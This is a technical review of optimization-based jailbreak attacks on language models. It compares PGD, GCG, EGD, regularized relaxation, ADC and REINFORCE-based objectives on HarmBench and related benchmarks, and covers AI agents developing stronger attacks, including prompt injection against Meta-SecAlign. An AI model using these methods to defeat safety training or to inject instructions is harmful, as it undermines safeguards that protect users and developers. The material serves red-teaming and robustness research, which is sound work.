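Chacko and colleagues started from the embedding attack by Schwinn and colleagues. For 20 positions on Llama 2 7B, such an attack adjusts 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, compared with PGD's 640,000 weights. To get text, it has to replace each embedding with the nearest token embedding. This works badly if the search has moved far from all real tokens, so they add a penalty to the loss:

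$$\lambda\,\lVert e - \bar{e}\rVert^2$$

Here $e$ is the embedding at one position, $\bar{e}$ is the average of all token embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

Regularized relaxation pulls embeddings toward the region where tokens lie, but it doesn't force them onto a token. In the earlier example with tokens at −1 and +1 and the loss $(z-3)^2$, a free embedding moves to $z = 3$. The average token is at 0, so the penalty is $\lambda z^2$ and the best embedding becomes $z = 3/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ this is 2, and with $\lambda = 2$ it is exactly the token at +1. But if the loss is $z^2$, the best embedding is at 0, midway between the tokens, with or without the penalty, because both the loss and the penalty are smallest there.

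In practice, Chacko and colleagues use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every number toward zero at each step. The average embedding is close to zero, so this has nearly the same effect. In common implementations, each number shrinks by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With their coefficient of 0.05, this is initially 0.5 percent per step on Llama 2 and Vicuna (learning rate 0.1) and 4 percent on MPT (learning rate 0.8). Their printed algorithm adds the gradient, which would raise the loss, but their update formula correctly subtracts it.

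The search starts from 20 exclamation marks with a little noise added and runs for 250 steps. It doesn't test any discrete prompts during the run, so each step takes 2 passes and the whole run takes about 500. The same number of steps takes 750 passes with EGD and 128,500 with GCG.

How much the penalty helps depends on the model. Chacko and colleagues also rounded the embeddings from Schwinn and colleagues' attack, and ran their own attack without weight decay:

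| Attack | Success on Llama 2 7B | Success on Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues' attack, rounded | 6.0% | 19.0% |
| Regularized relaxation, no decay | 33.0% | 19.5% |
| Decay of 0.05 | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| Decay of 0.1 | 40.5% | 58.5% |

On Vicuna, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. On Llama 2, most of it comes from the other changes, which include AdamW, the noise, gradient clipping and a decreasing learning rate.

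Rounding can even improve the reply. In three examples that Chacko and colleagues print, the continuous embeddings made the model begin with the target opening and then repeat meaningless fragments. The rounded tokens made it answer the request coherently, though without the opening that the search had optimized for.

### EGD and regularized relaxation on the same test

Biswas and Chacko belong to the same group at Florida State University, and their papers share a test. It uses the first 50 requests from each of four collections: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. A reply counts as harmful only if Llama 3 8B judges it harmful and a second model, Beaver-Cost, scores it above a threshold. The first number in each cell below is for a threshold of 5, the second for 10:

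| Model | GCG | EGD | Regularized relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5%, 10.0% | 20.5%, 14.5% | 38.0%, 31.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.5%, 21.0% | 31.5%, 25.5% | 63.0%, 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5%, 45.0% | 60.0%, 54.5% | 67.0%, 60.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 47.5%, 45.5% | 50.5%, 47.0% | 54.5%, 45.5% |
| MPT 7B | 43.0%, 42.0% | 45.5%, 39.0% | 52.0%, 42.0% |

GCG has identical scores in both papers, so EGD and regularized relaxation can be compared directly. The scoring is strict, and GCG succeeded on only about a quarter of requests to Vicuna, compared with 99.4 percent in Hu and colleagues' test, though it ran for half as many steps here. At the lower threshold, EGD beats GCG on every model, but with 200 requests the difference exceeds two standard errors only on Mistral. Regularized relaxation clearly beats GCG on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. Part of its advantage over EGD may come from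 more careful tuning, since its learning rate differs by model while EGD used 0.1 throughout.

Biswas and colleagues report that EGD's median loss fell to nearly zero within 200 steps on every model, but it succeeded on only a fifth of requests to Llama 2. The relaxation gap could explain the difference if they plotted the relaxed loss. If they plotted the discrete loss, Llama 2 must often have given the compliant opening without a reply that the judges considered harmful enough.

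Biswas and colleagues also optimized one suffix for all 50 requests in each collection. Compared with optimizing a separate suffix for each request, this lowered the success rate from 50.5 to 25.5 percent on Falcon and from 20.5 to 12.5 percent on Llama 2, but raised it from 31.5 to 37.5 percent on Vicuna. The separate searches could also have chosen the shared suffix, so on Vicuna they evidently missed the most harmful suffixes. Biswas and colleagues also tried the suffixes on other models, with some success on GPT-3.5.

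Both papers show run times only in charts. Biswas and colleagues timed four attacks for a fixed number of steps, and EGD was the fastest. Chacko and colleagues report that their attack is nearly a hundred times faster than GCG. Most of that gap arises because GCG uses 257 times as many passes per step.

Both teams also compared their attacks with PGD, but Geisler and colleagues had not released their code, so each team reimplemented PGD from the published description. Chacko and colleagues consider their results consistent with the original ones. The PGD scores in both papers depend on how the teams handled the errors in the pseudocode.

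### How soon each attack forces a choice

The four attacks differ in when they push a position toward a single token, and in what triggers the push:

| Attack | Signal | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ADC | Errors in the target opening | From 10 errors down with 32,000 tokens; one token per position at 0 errors |
| PGD | A schedule, adjusted by the relaxation gap | Full strength after 100 steps, then in 60-step cycles |
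| EGD | A schedule | Penalties grow a hundredfold during the run but never force a single token |
| Regularized relaxation | None | One rounding after the last step |

ADC can force the choice of real tokens earliest, possibly from the first step, because a model often predicts the later words of an opening once it has the earlier ones. Regularized relaxation makes the choice last, yet it beat EGD on all five models at the lower threshold. A late choice therefore doesn't by itself make an attack fail, at least if the embeddings stay near real tokens.

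The signal used to tighten the limit may matter more than the timing. On Llama 2, ADC's fixed limits did much worse than its adaptive one, with the same optimizer and number of starts. But ADC sets the adaptive limit by counting errors on the relaxed prompt, which may predict the opening correctly only because its tokens are mixtures. If the errors return when ADC forces single tokens, it has to loosen the limit and try again. PGD's relaxation gap measures that problem directly by comparing the relaxed prompt with the real prompt it would become.

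## Measured against GCG: time, computation and tuning

The claim that PGD can match GCG with a tenth of the computation comes from a 2024 experiment by Geisler and colleagues. They picked 100 of Zou and colleagues' harmful requests at random and used them to attack Vicuna 1.3, Falcon and Falcon Instruct, each with 7 billion parameters. All runs used a single A100. PGD's times are averages over batches of 25 requests, so a reported time of 60 seconds per request means that the whole batch ran for 25 minutes.

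They report these results for Vicuna:

| Attack | Success after 60 seconds per request | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

With 100 requests, PGD's four-point lead over GCG is less than one standard error, so the two attacks were about equally successful after a minute. The tenfold figure seems to come from plots of the target opening's probability over time, which show how long each attack needed to reach the same probability. It is also the largest gap observed, since the claim is that PGD is "up to one order of magnitude" faster.

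### What 60 seconds buys

In 60 seconds, PGD takes about 1,700 steps and GCG takes 18. A PGD step takes three passes through the model, one of them backward. Memory limited GCG to 256 candidates per step on Vicuna, half the usual number, so each of its steps took 258 passes. The totals for PGD and GCG are

$$1{,}692 \times 3 = 5{,}076 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 18 \times 258 = 4{,}644$$

The 9 percent difference is smaller than the rounding error in GCG's 0.3 steps per second. Both attacks therefore do about the same amount of GPU work, and any advantage of PGD must come from how it uses its passes. GCG used 99 percent of its passes to test 4,608 single-token swaps, of which it kept 18. PGD used two thirds of its passes to compute gradients, and each gradient adjusted the weights at every position.

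GBDA ran slightly faster than PGD but succeeded less than half as often, so fast steps alone don't make an attack effective. The small difference in speed also shows that PGD's projections add very little time.

The comparison of totals depends on how one counts a backward pass. Hu and colleagues count it as one forward pass, but in training it takes about twice as much computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks by the computation they use, starts from the ratio of two and adds 50 percent for GCG's handling of the vocabulary, which makes three. The choice hardly affects GCG but makes a large difference for PGD:

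| Backward pass counts as | PGD step | GCG step | PGD in 60 s | GCG in 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 forward pass | 3 | 258 | 5,076 | 4,644 |
| 2 forward passes | 4 | 259 | 6,768 | 4,662 |
| 3 forward passes | 5 | 260 | 8,460 | 4,680 |

*Risk Under Pressure* reports that varying the count between two and four changes the estimated computation for a GCG step by about 1 percent on large models, even with only 128 candidates. For a PGD step, the change would be 20 percent in either direction. The choice of convention can therefore make PGD look noticeably more compute-intensive relative to GCG.

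### An easy target and a tuned attack

GCG started from 20 exclamation marks and changed one token per step, so after 18 steps it could not have replaced them all. It still succeeded on 83 percent of requests. Vicuna is so easy to attack that the experiment covers less than 4 percent of a standard 500-step GCG run, and it provides little evidence about models that resist for longer. Falcon is not much harder to attack, since the plain version has had no chat training. Geisler and colleagues also scored the replies by refusal matching, which is less reliable than a judge model.

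Geisler and colleagues tuned PGD by trying 128 random configurations on Vicuna, running each for 1,000 steps on 50 prompts, half of the test set. They ran the same search twice for GBDA, once for each of two ways of lowering its temperature, so a lack of tuning does not explain its poor result. They describe no such search for GCG.

The Falcon results are a better test in this respect because Geisler and colleagues kept the settings they had found on Vicuna. But memory limited GCG to 160 candidates on these models, fewer than a third of the standard number. A smaller batch makes each step faster but gives GCG fewer swaps to choose from, so its best setting under a time limit could be above or below 160.

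### The same attacks on HarmBench

In 2025, Geisler and colleagues compared the two attacks again, this time on the 200 standard requests in HarmBench. Their main interest was the REINFORCE objective, but they also ran both attacks with the ordinary affirmative loss. GCG used its standard 500 steps and 512 candidates, and PGD ran for 5,000 steps. The HarmBench classifier judged replies of up to 512 tokens:

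| Model | GCG | PGD | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% | +22 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% | +1 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% | −1 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% | −9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% | −15 |

GCG and PGD have almost identical averages, 54.6 and 54.2 percent, but they differ widely on individual models. PGD leads on Llama 3 by more than four standard errors and GCG leads on Llama 2 by more than three, so neither lead is likely to be chance. GCG's lead on Gemma 7B is just under two standard errors.

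PGD reached this average with far less computation. Its 5,000 steps take 15,000 passes per request, about one seventeenth of the 257,000 that GCG takes. At the 2024 speeds, those steps would take three minutes per request, while 500 GCG steps with 256 candidates would take 28 minutes. These times are rough estimates because the models and batch sizes had changed, but they agree with the original claim of a tenfold gain. This comparison also used stricter scoring and harder models than the 2024 experiment.

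GCG's success rates on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 1.5 are close to those in HarmBench's own tests, so it was not a weak baseline. PGD had two advantages besides its gradient steps. It could choose 50 tokens to GCG's 20, and it could reuse suffixes from other requests in its batch. Geisler and colleagues did not test how much either advantage contributed.

Neither attack was retuned for these models, so PGD still used the settings from the search on Vicuna 1.3. Those settings may have hurt its performance on Llama 2, although they worked very well on Llama 3.

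The difference between PGD's results on Llama 2 and Llama 3 remains unexplained. Llama 3's larger vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens compared with 32,000 for Llama 2, could favor PGD because its gradient step covers every token, while GCG tests 512 swaps on both models. But PGD did no better than GCG on either Gemma model, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The fixed target opening isn't the whole reason either, because PGD remained weak on Llama 2 with the REINFORCE objective.

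A tester who used only PGD would have ranked Llama 3 as far easier to jailbreak than Llama 2, while one who used only GCG would have found them about equally hard. If the two attacks succeed on different requests, running both would find more jailbreaks than either alone. Adding PGD to a full GCG run would increase the number of passes by only 6 percent.

### Rebuilt versions of PGD

The Florida State group built its own version of PGD, and Biswas and colleagues included it in the test on which they compared EGD with GCG. At the lower score threshold, the results were:

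| Model | GCG | Rebuilt PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 25.5% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 47.5% | 25.0% |
| MPT 7B | 43.0% | 24.5% |

The rebuilt PGD did about as well as GCG on Vicuna and Mistral but much worse on Falcon and MPT. The Falcon result is the most surprising, because Geisler and colleagues had found PGD more efficient on Falcon Instruct, among other models. Chacko and colleagues report exactly the same scores, so the two papers probably describe one set of runs and should count as a single piece of evidence. Chacko and colleagues also used a higher threshold, at which PGD scored slightly lower than GCG on Vicuna too, at 18.5 against 21 percent.

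Both papers gave every attack the same number of steps, which Chacko and colleagues set at 250. This gave GCG far more computation, because 250 steps take 128,500 passes for GCG and 750 for PGD. At the speeds of the 2024 experiment, PGD would have finished in 9 seconds and GCG in 14 minutes. The test therefore can't show which attack is more efficient, and PGD's results on Vicuna and Mistral are good given that it used only 0.6 percent as many passes as GCG.

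The settings probably also held PGD back. Biswas and colleagues list a step size of 0.01, compared with 0.11 in Geisler and colleagues' experiments. Adam moves a weight by roughly the step size at each step, so with a constant step size, a weight could move a total of about 2.5 in 250 steps at 0.01, compared with 550 in 5,000 steps at 0.11. A run of 250 steps also leaves little time for PGD's restarts and learning-rate cycles, neither of which begins before step 100.

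This is a common problem with baselines. A team proposing a new attack knows its own method well and has good reason to tune it, but may have to reconstruct competing methods from a few pages of description. The description of PGD also contained errors. Geisler and colleagues published code with their 2025 paper, so researchers making later comparisons no longer have to start from the pseudocode.

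### A benchmark with equal computation

In *Claudini* (2026), the largest comparison so far, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues implemented 33 published attacks and gave each the same number of FLOPs. Each attack searched for a 15-token suffix, with no request before it, that would make the model output 10 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Unlike in jailbreaking, the model has no reason to refuse this output, and no stock phrase makes it more likely, so the task measures how well an attack searches, separately from how well its loss captures harmfulness.

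To compare the methods on search alone, Panfilov and colleagues removed features designed for jailbreaking. In PGD, they changed one default, weighting all ten target tokens equally. The original loss gives the first token five times as much weight as the others, because a model that begins with "Sure" has often stopped refusing. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a method that ranks poorly in this benchmark may still be a good jailbreak attack.

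Each attack had $10^{17}$ FLOPs per target. Panfilov and colleagues count 2 FLOPs per parameter and token for a forward pass and 4 for a backward pass. With 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens, leaving out the chat template, a forward pass costs

$$2 \times 7\times 10^{9} \times 25 = 3.5 \times 10^{11}$$

The FLOP budget allows about 286,000 forward passes, enough for 555 steps of GCG with 512 candidates, slightly more than a standard run. PGD could take about 71,000 steps, 14 times as many as in the HarmBench test. If a backward pass for an attack takes only as much compute as a forward pass, the rule overstates PGD's compute by a third, and PGD should have had about 95,000 steps.

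These are the average losses on targets that Panfilov and colleagues had set aside for testing:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
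| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |

Panfilov and colleagues define the loss as a sum over the ten tokens, but the reported values only make sense as per-token averages. A model that gave all of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens equal probability would have an average loss of $\ln 32{,}000 = 10.4$. GBDA and PEZ ended above that on Llama 2, so the target was still less likely than if the model had chosen tokens uniformly at random. A loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.2 percent per token, which is far better than chance but still much too low to force the model to produce the target.

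GCG, PGD and ADC have practically the same mean loss. PGD had a lower loss than GCG on Qwen and Llama 2, a higher loss on Gemma 7B, and about the same loss on the other two models. Most of these differences are smaller than the spread between targets. ADC's results varied much more between models. It almost solved Gemma 2 2B, where GCG's loss was over six times as high, but it was the worst of the three on Qwen and Llama 2. Gemma 2 2B is also smaller, so the same number of FLOPs allows about three times as many steps, which may partly explain why most losses are lowest there.

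PGD did clearly worse than GCG on Llama 2 and clearly better on Llama 3 in the HarmBench test, but here it did slightly better on Llama 2 and no better on Llama 3. Its weak HarmBench result on Llama 2 could therefore have more to do with refusals, or with a run that was too short, than with a general inability to optimize prompts for that model.

With equal computation, PGD only matched GCG on the benchmark's random targets, although on HarmBench it had matched GCG's average with a seventeenth of the passes. Either PGD stops improving long before 71,000 steps, or its advantage on HarmBench does not carry over to random targets. A test at a single amount of computation can't distinguish between these explanations, and only a curve of loss against computation would show whether PGD achieves most of its improvement sooner than GCG.

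FLOP counts also don't measure how efficiently an attack uses the hardware. With only one target to attack, PGD's 71,000 small sequential steps would take much longer on a GPU than GCG's 555 large ones.

All three attacks were far from the best possible result. GPT-5.5, one of the AI agents that Panfilov and colleagues later used, placed the target in the starting suffix, which was long enough to contain it. The search then only had to get the model to repeat the target, and it reached a loss of 0.04 on Qwen. Panfilov and colleagues excluded this trick from the comparison because it does not test the optimizer. But the result proves that suffixes with almost no loss exist, so GCG and PGD had losses of more than 7 on Qwen because their searches failed to find them. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about earlier text attacks, using test cases with known solutions.

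Eight attacks had a lower mean loss than PGD, and all of them search over real tokens. The best was a version of I-GCG with a mean of 3.23, followed by TAO with 3.26. (This is not Jia and colleagues' I-GCG, which the benchmark calls MC-GCG.) A relaxed attack that matches the 2023 GCG therefore now does worse than the best discrete searches.

Regularized relaxation came second to last, with a mean of 16.48, although Chacko and colleagues had found it better than GCG on all five of their models at the lower threshold. The difference in tasks may explain this. A jailbreak can succeed even if rounding the embeddings destroys the target opening, as happened in the examples Chacko and colleagues print. In the benchmark only the exact target counts, and the attack doesn't test real tokens until its last step.

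### What tuning changed

Panfilov and colleagues then asked how much better the existing attacks could be with other settings. They took the 25 best and used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to try 100 configurations of each on Qwen2.5 7B. They evaluated the 12 most promising results on new targets and on all five models:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Mean |
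|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, default | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| ADC, default | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |

Tuning improved GCG on every model, including the four that Optuna had not used. With the better settings, GCG, which dates from 2023, had the same mean as TAO, which Xu and colleagues published three years later. Tuning GCG could therefore have produced much of the progress that papers report over it.

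ADC improved about as much as could be hoped on Qwen but got worse on all four other models. On Llama 2, its loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89, which is no better than chance. This is likely because ADC multiplies the raw gradient by a fixed learning rate, so the right learning rate depends on how steep the loss is for a given model. GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens, and doubling the gradient doesn't change the ranking. PGD should have some of the same protection because it uses Adam, which divides out the size of the gradient.

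That remains a guess for PGD, because Panfilov and colleagues did not include a tuned version of it among the 12 they evaluated. Comparing tuned GCG at 3.26 with default PGD at 4.44 would repeat the imbalance of the 2024 experiment in the opposite direction. The results show that tuning can shift GCG's mean by more than one unit, so the 0.01 difference between the default versions of GCG and PGD is weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

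Baseline results can even change between versions of the same paper. In an earlier abstract of *Claudini*, existing attacks succeeded on at most 10 percent of harmful requests against an OpenAI safety classifier. In the current version, the best existing attack reaches 47.5 percent.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

Optuna can change an attack's settings but not its algorithm. Panfilov and colleagues therefore gave the same task to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that can write and run code. Claude had the code and results of all the published attacks. In each round it used the earlier results to write a new variant, then ran it on a GPU. It made 100 attempts, first on Qwen, then on Llama 2 and finally on Gemma 7B.

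Claude began with modified versions of GCG, the better of which had a loss of 4.15 on Qwen. Its sixth attempt combined ADC with the LSGM technique, and after some tuning the loss fell to 0.54. A separate run with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 arrived at the same combination. Neither agent had seen the other's work, but their agreement is less remarkable because both started from the same library, in which the strongest attack was a version of I-GCG with LSGM.

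Each part of a language model adds its output to a running vector, so the gradient can flow back through that part's computation or directly past it. LSGM multiplies the gradient that flows through the computation by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, so a path through $k$ computations is scaled by $\gamma^k$. With Claude's value of 0.85, a path through ten computations keeps 20 percent of its strength, compared with 0.1 percent at the original value of 0.5. Direct paths keep their full strength. The result is no longer the true slope of the loss, but the true slope is only reliable near the current point, and ADC takes very large steps.

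The agents also changed how ADC divides its computation. Claude reduced the number of parallel searches from 16 to 6 and Kimi to 8, so that each search could take two to three times as many steps. ADC averages the loss over all the searches, which divides every gradient by the number of searches. With the default learning rate of 160 and 16 searches, each search has an effective learning rate of 10, so changing the number of searches also changes the step size. Claude summed the losses instead and set the learning rate to 10, which keeps the step size at its original value.

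The table compares two of Claude's variants, numbered 82 and 63, with the attacks they had to beat:

| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's variant 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |
| Claude's variant 63 | 0.41 | 4.70 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2.14 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
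| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| PGD, default | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |

The best variants had mean losses between 1.85 and 2.14, lower than any published attack, tuned or not. The gain extended to Llama 3 8B, which Claude had not used during development. Variant 82 reduced the loss on that model to 0.77, from 2.57 for default ADC. A loss of 0.77 means a typical probability of 46 percent per token, compared with 3 percent for GCG's loss of 3.55. A relaxed search can therefore do much better than GCG for the same computation, but achieving this took a new combination of methods and dozens of rounds of tuning.

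Llama 2 was again the exception. Default GCG, with a loss of 4.15, and default PGD both beat the two variants there, even though Claude had spent 44 of its 100 attempts on that model. On Gemma 2 2B, default ADC also beat both variants, with a loss of 0.27. No single attack was best on all five models, so a tester who relied on the one with the lowest mean loss would still overestimate how robust some models are.

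In one of its less successful attempts, Claude added LSGM to PGD, reached a loss of 8.66 on Qwen, and did not pursue the idea. In another, it replaced ADC's error count with a sparsity rule based on entropy, which is closer to PGD's projection, and the loss rose to 12.1. A third attempt, which used only the sign of the gradient, gave a loss of 10.7. The last two results seem to favor ADC's way of enforcing sparsity and its use of the gradient's magnitude as well as its sign.

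But each of them is based on a single version that Claude never tuned. Claude's first attempt at summing ADC's losses also looked like a failure, with a loss of 9.1. Combining it with a mild form of LSGM, followed by 46 rounds of adjustments, led to variant 82. PGD might have improved as much with the same amount of tuning.

The agents depended heavily on the published attacks. Given only GCG and internet access, Claude reached a best loss of 2.12 on its training targets, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. GPT-5.5 stalled at 6.03 without the library and reached 1.06 with it. Panfilov and colleagues found little that was fundamentally new in the agents' attacks. The relaxed methods were evidently better than their default results had suggested, and nobody had yet combined the right existing techniques.

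The improved search also worked on a practical task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model has to process, to override the user's request. Panfilov and colleagues tested it on Meta-SecAlign, a family of Llama models that Meta trained to ignore such instructions. The attack had to make the model print a fixed word instead of doing the user's task. On the 70-billion-parameter version, each agent's best variant succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best tuned baseline succeeded in 82 percent. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's variant succeeded in 92 percent and Claude's in 84 percent. The agents had developed these attacks on much smaller models and random targets, without using Meta-SecAlign. However, the attacks fed token numbers directly to the model, so some of the suffixes might change when converted to text and back.

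When Panfilov and colleagues had Claude develop attacks against the OpenAI safety classifier, the best ones it found were GCG-style discrete searches, so relaxation did not give the agents their best attacks on every problem.

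## Optimizing for judged harm instead of a fixed reply

A better search improves a jailbreak only if a lower loss makes a harmful reply more likely. The affirmative objective doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards only the compliant opening. In an example from Geisler and colleagues' 2025 paper, GCG found a suffix that gave the opening a probability of over 60 percent on Gemma 1.1 7B. The attack had almost met its objective, but Gemma continued with a harmless reply that almost mocked the request.

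### A low loss and a harmless reply

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, examined how often this happens. They ran GCG against Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and labeled 800 replies by hand, counting a reply as harmful only if it was complete, realistic and on topic, which is a stricter standard than HarmBench's. Roughly 90 percent of the attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused, while Gemma 2 usually began to comply and then gave an incomplete or useless answer. Suffixes with a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more of these answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80 percent.

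Zhu and colleagues then wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. The failure rates stayed high, so a perfect optimizer would not have solved the problem.

An objective is consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The affirmative objective is not consistent. Suppose suffix A makes the affirmative opening 90 percent likely, but only 10 percent of replies with that opening are harmful. Suffix B makes the opening 30 percent likely, and 80 percent of those replies are harmful. Ignoring replies with other openings, A produces a harmful reply 9 percent of the time and B 24 percent. The affirmative loss is lower for A (0.11) than for B (1.20), so the search would choose A, the weaker attack.

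The standard opening can also be harder to elicit than necessary. For example, Llama 3 tends to start its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues shortened "Sure, here" to "Here", GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

### Choosing a better opening

Their method, AdvPrefix, keeps a fixed opening but selects it for each model and request. Models without refusal training write candidate openings. For each candidate, Zhu and colleagues measure how improbable it is before the attack and how often the target model continues it harmfully. With $p$ for the opening's initial probability and $s$ for the share of harmful continuations, they look for a low value of

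$$-\log p - 20 \log s$$

An opening with an initial loss of 10 and a harmful share of 0.2 scores 42.2, while one with a loss of 25 and a share of 0.6 scores 35.2. Lower scores are better, so AdvPrefix ranks the second opening higher even though it is harder to elicit. The attack can also target several openings at once by minimizing the negative logarithm of their summed probabilities.

With 40-token suffixes and four openings per request, GCG's success rate rose from 16 to 70 percent on Llama 3 and from 10 to 53 percent on Gemma 2. It rose less on Llama 2, from 26 to 38 percent. Zhu and colleagues used their own judge model both to select the openings and to score the attacks, but they report similar relative gains with three other judges.

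### Expected harm as the objective

Even a well-chosen opening is only a proxy for a harmful reply. Geisler and colleagues instead score whole replies with a judge model and maximize the expected score:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(y)\big] = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a reply and $R(y)$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1. If the score is an accurate probability that the reply is harmful, $J(x)$ is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply. This objective is consistent by construction, to the extent that the judge is accurate.

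There are far too many possible replies to add up, and drawing a reply is a discrete choice without a usable gradient. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that is common in reinforcement learning, avoids both problems. The judge sees the original request without the suffix, so $R(y)$ does not depend on the suffix and only $P$ has to be differentiated. Because $\nabla \log P = \nabla P / P$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla P(y \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log P(y \mid x)\big]$$

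The last expression is an average over replies, which the attack can estimate from a few samples. Each sample requires the judge's score and the gradient of the reply's log-probability, but no gradient from the judge. The affirmative objective uses the same kind of log-probability gradient for its opening.

An estimate from a few samples is noisy. To reduce the noise, Geisler and colleagues subtract from each score the average score of the other replies, called the leave-one-out baseline. With $K$ replies, the weight of reply $i$ is

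$$w_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(y_j)$$

If the replies are sampled independently, the baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all replies sum to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log P$ is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline that doesn't depend on reply $i$.

Suppose the model writes three replies and the judge scores them 1, 0 and 0:

| Reply | Score | Average of the others | Weight | Effect of the gradient |
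|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | Makes it likelier |
| Second | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Makes it less likely |
| Third | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Makes it less likely |

The loss is the first reply's cross-entropy minus half the cross-entropy of each of the other two replies. Without the baseline, the weights would be 1, 0 and 0, and the harmless replies would contribute nothing to the loss.

If all three scores were equal, every weight would be zero and the search would stop. Geisler and colleagues therefore include an imaginary reply with a score of 0.1 in each baseline. Three harmless replies then each have a weight of −0.03, so the search moves away from all of them, while three harmful replies each have a weight of +0.3. In the example above, the weights become 0.97, −0.37 and −0.37.

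### Which replies the attack scores

At the start of an attack on a safety-trained model, nearly every sampled reply is a refusal. Random samples alone would give the search almost nothing to move toward, so Geisler and colleagues use up to four replies in each step:

- The seed reply is normally the usual compliant opening, which the model extends to 128 tokens. The original opening counts as at least 0.5, whatever the judge's score.
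- The greedy reply takes the most probable token at every position.
- The random reply is a sample at a temperature of 0.7, which favors probable tokens.
- The harmful reply comes from earlier in the search. The attack adds it once it has found a reply with a score above 0.2, and replaces it when it finds a better one.

This selection biases the estimate because the model might almost never write the seed reply on its own. Geisler and colleagues accept the bias because the selection makes the search more efficient, so the attack they ran only approximates the gradient derived above. The affirmative objective is the extreme case, in which the opening is the only reply and its score is fixed at 1.

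The attack also weights the tokens within a reply, with the first token counting five times as much as the 128th. If two replies share a beginning, the shared part receives the higher of their two scores. Otherwise, a reply that turned into a refusal late would lower the score of its harmful beginning.

The score comes from HarmBench's judge, which answers "yes" if it considers a reply harmful. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ is the probability of "yes" and $p_{\text{other}}$ that of the most likely other token, the reward is

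$$R = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{other}}}$$

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and its next most likely answer 0.3, the reward is 0.67. The reward exceeds 0.5 exactly when "yes" is the judge's most likely answer. In practice it is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it gives little information about whether a failed attack was getting closer to success. In GCG, the judge therefore also scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply.

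Later attacks also use graded scores. *Red-TTT* (2026) keeps the HarmBench judge's continuous probability in its reward to distinguish between failed candidates. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 88 percent success when the reward is a judge's score from 0 to 10, compared with 82 percent when it is yes or no. That attack trains a program to choose among ways of rewriting a prompt over several turns, so the result may not apply to suffix searches.

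### Why PGD pays more for it

Each PGD step now starts by discretizing the current weights, and the model replies to the resulting prompt. The judge scores the replies, and the attack computes the gradient of the weighted loss at the relaxed prompt. Adam and the two projections work as before. GCG uses the new loss both to shortlist swaps and to choose among the 512 candidates. The model generates replies only for the current prompt, and GCG then measures how likely each candidate makes those replies.

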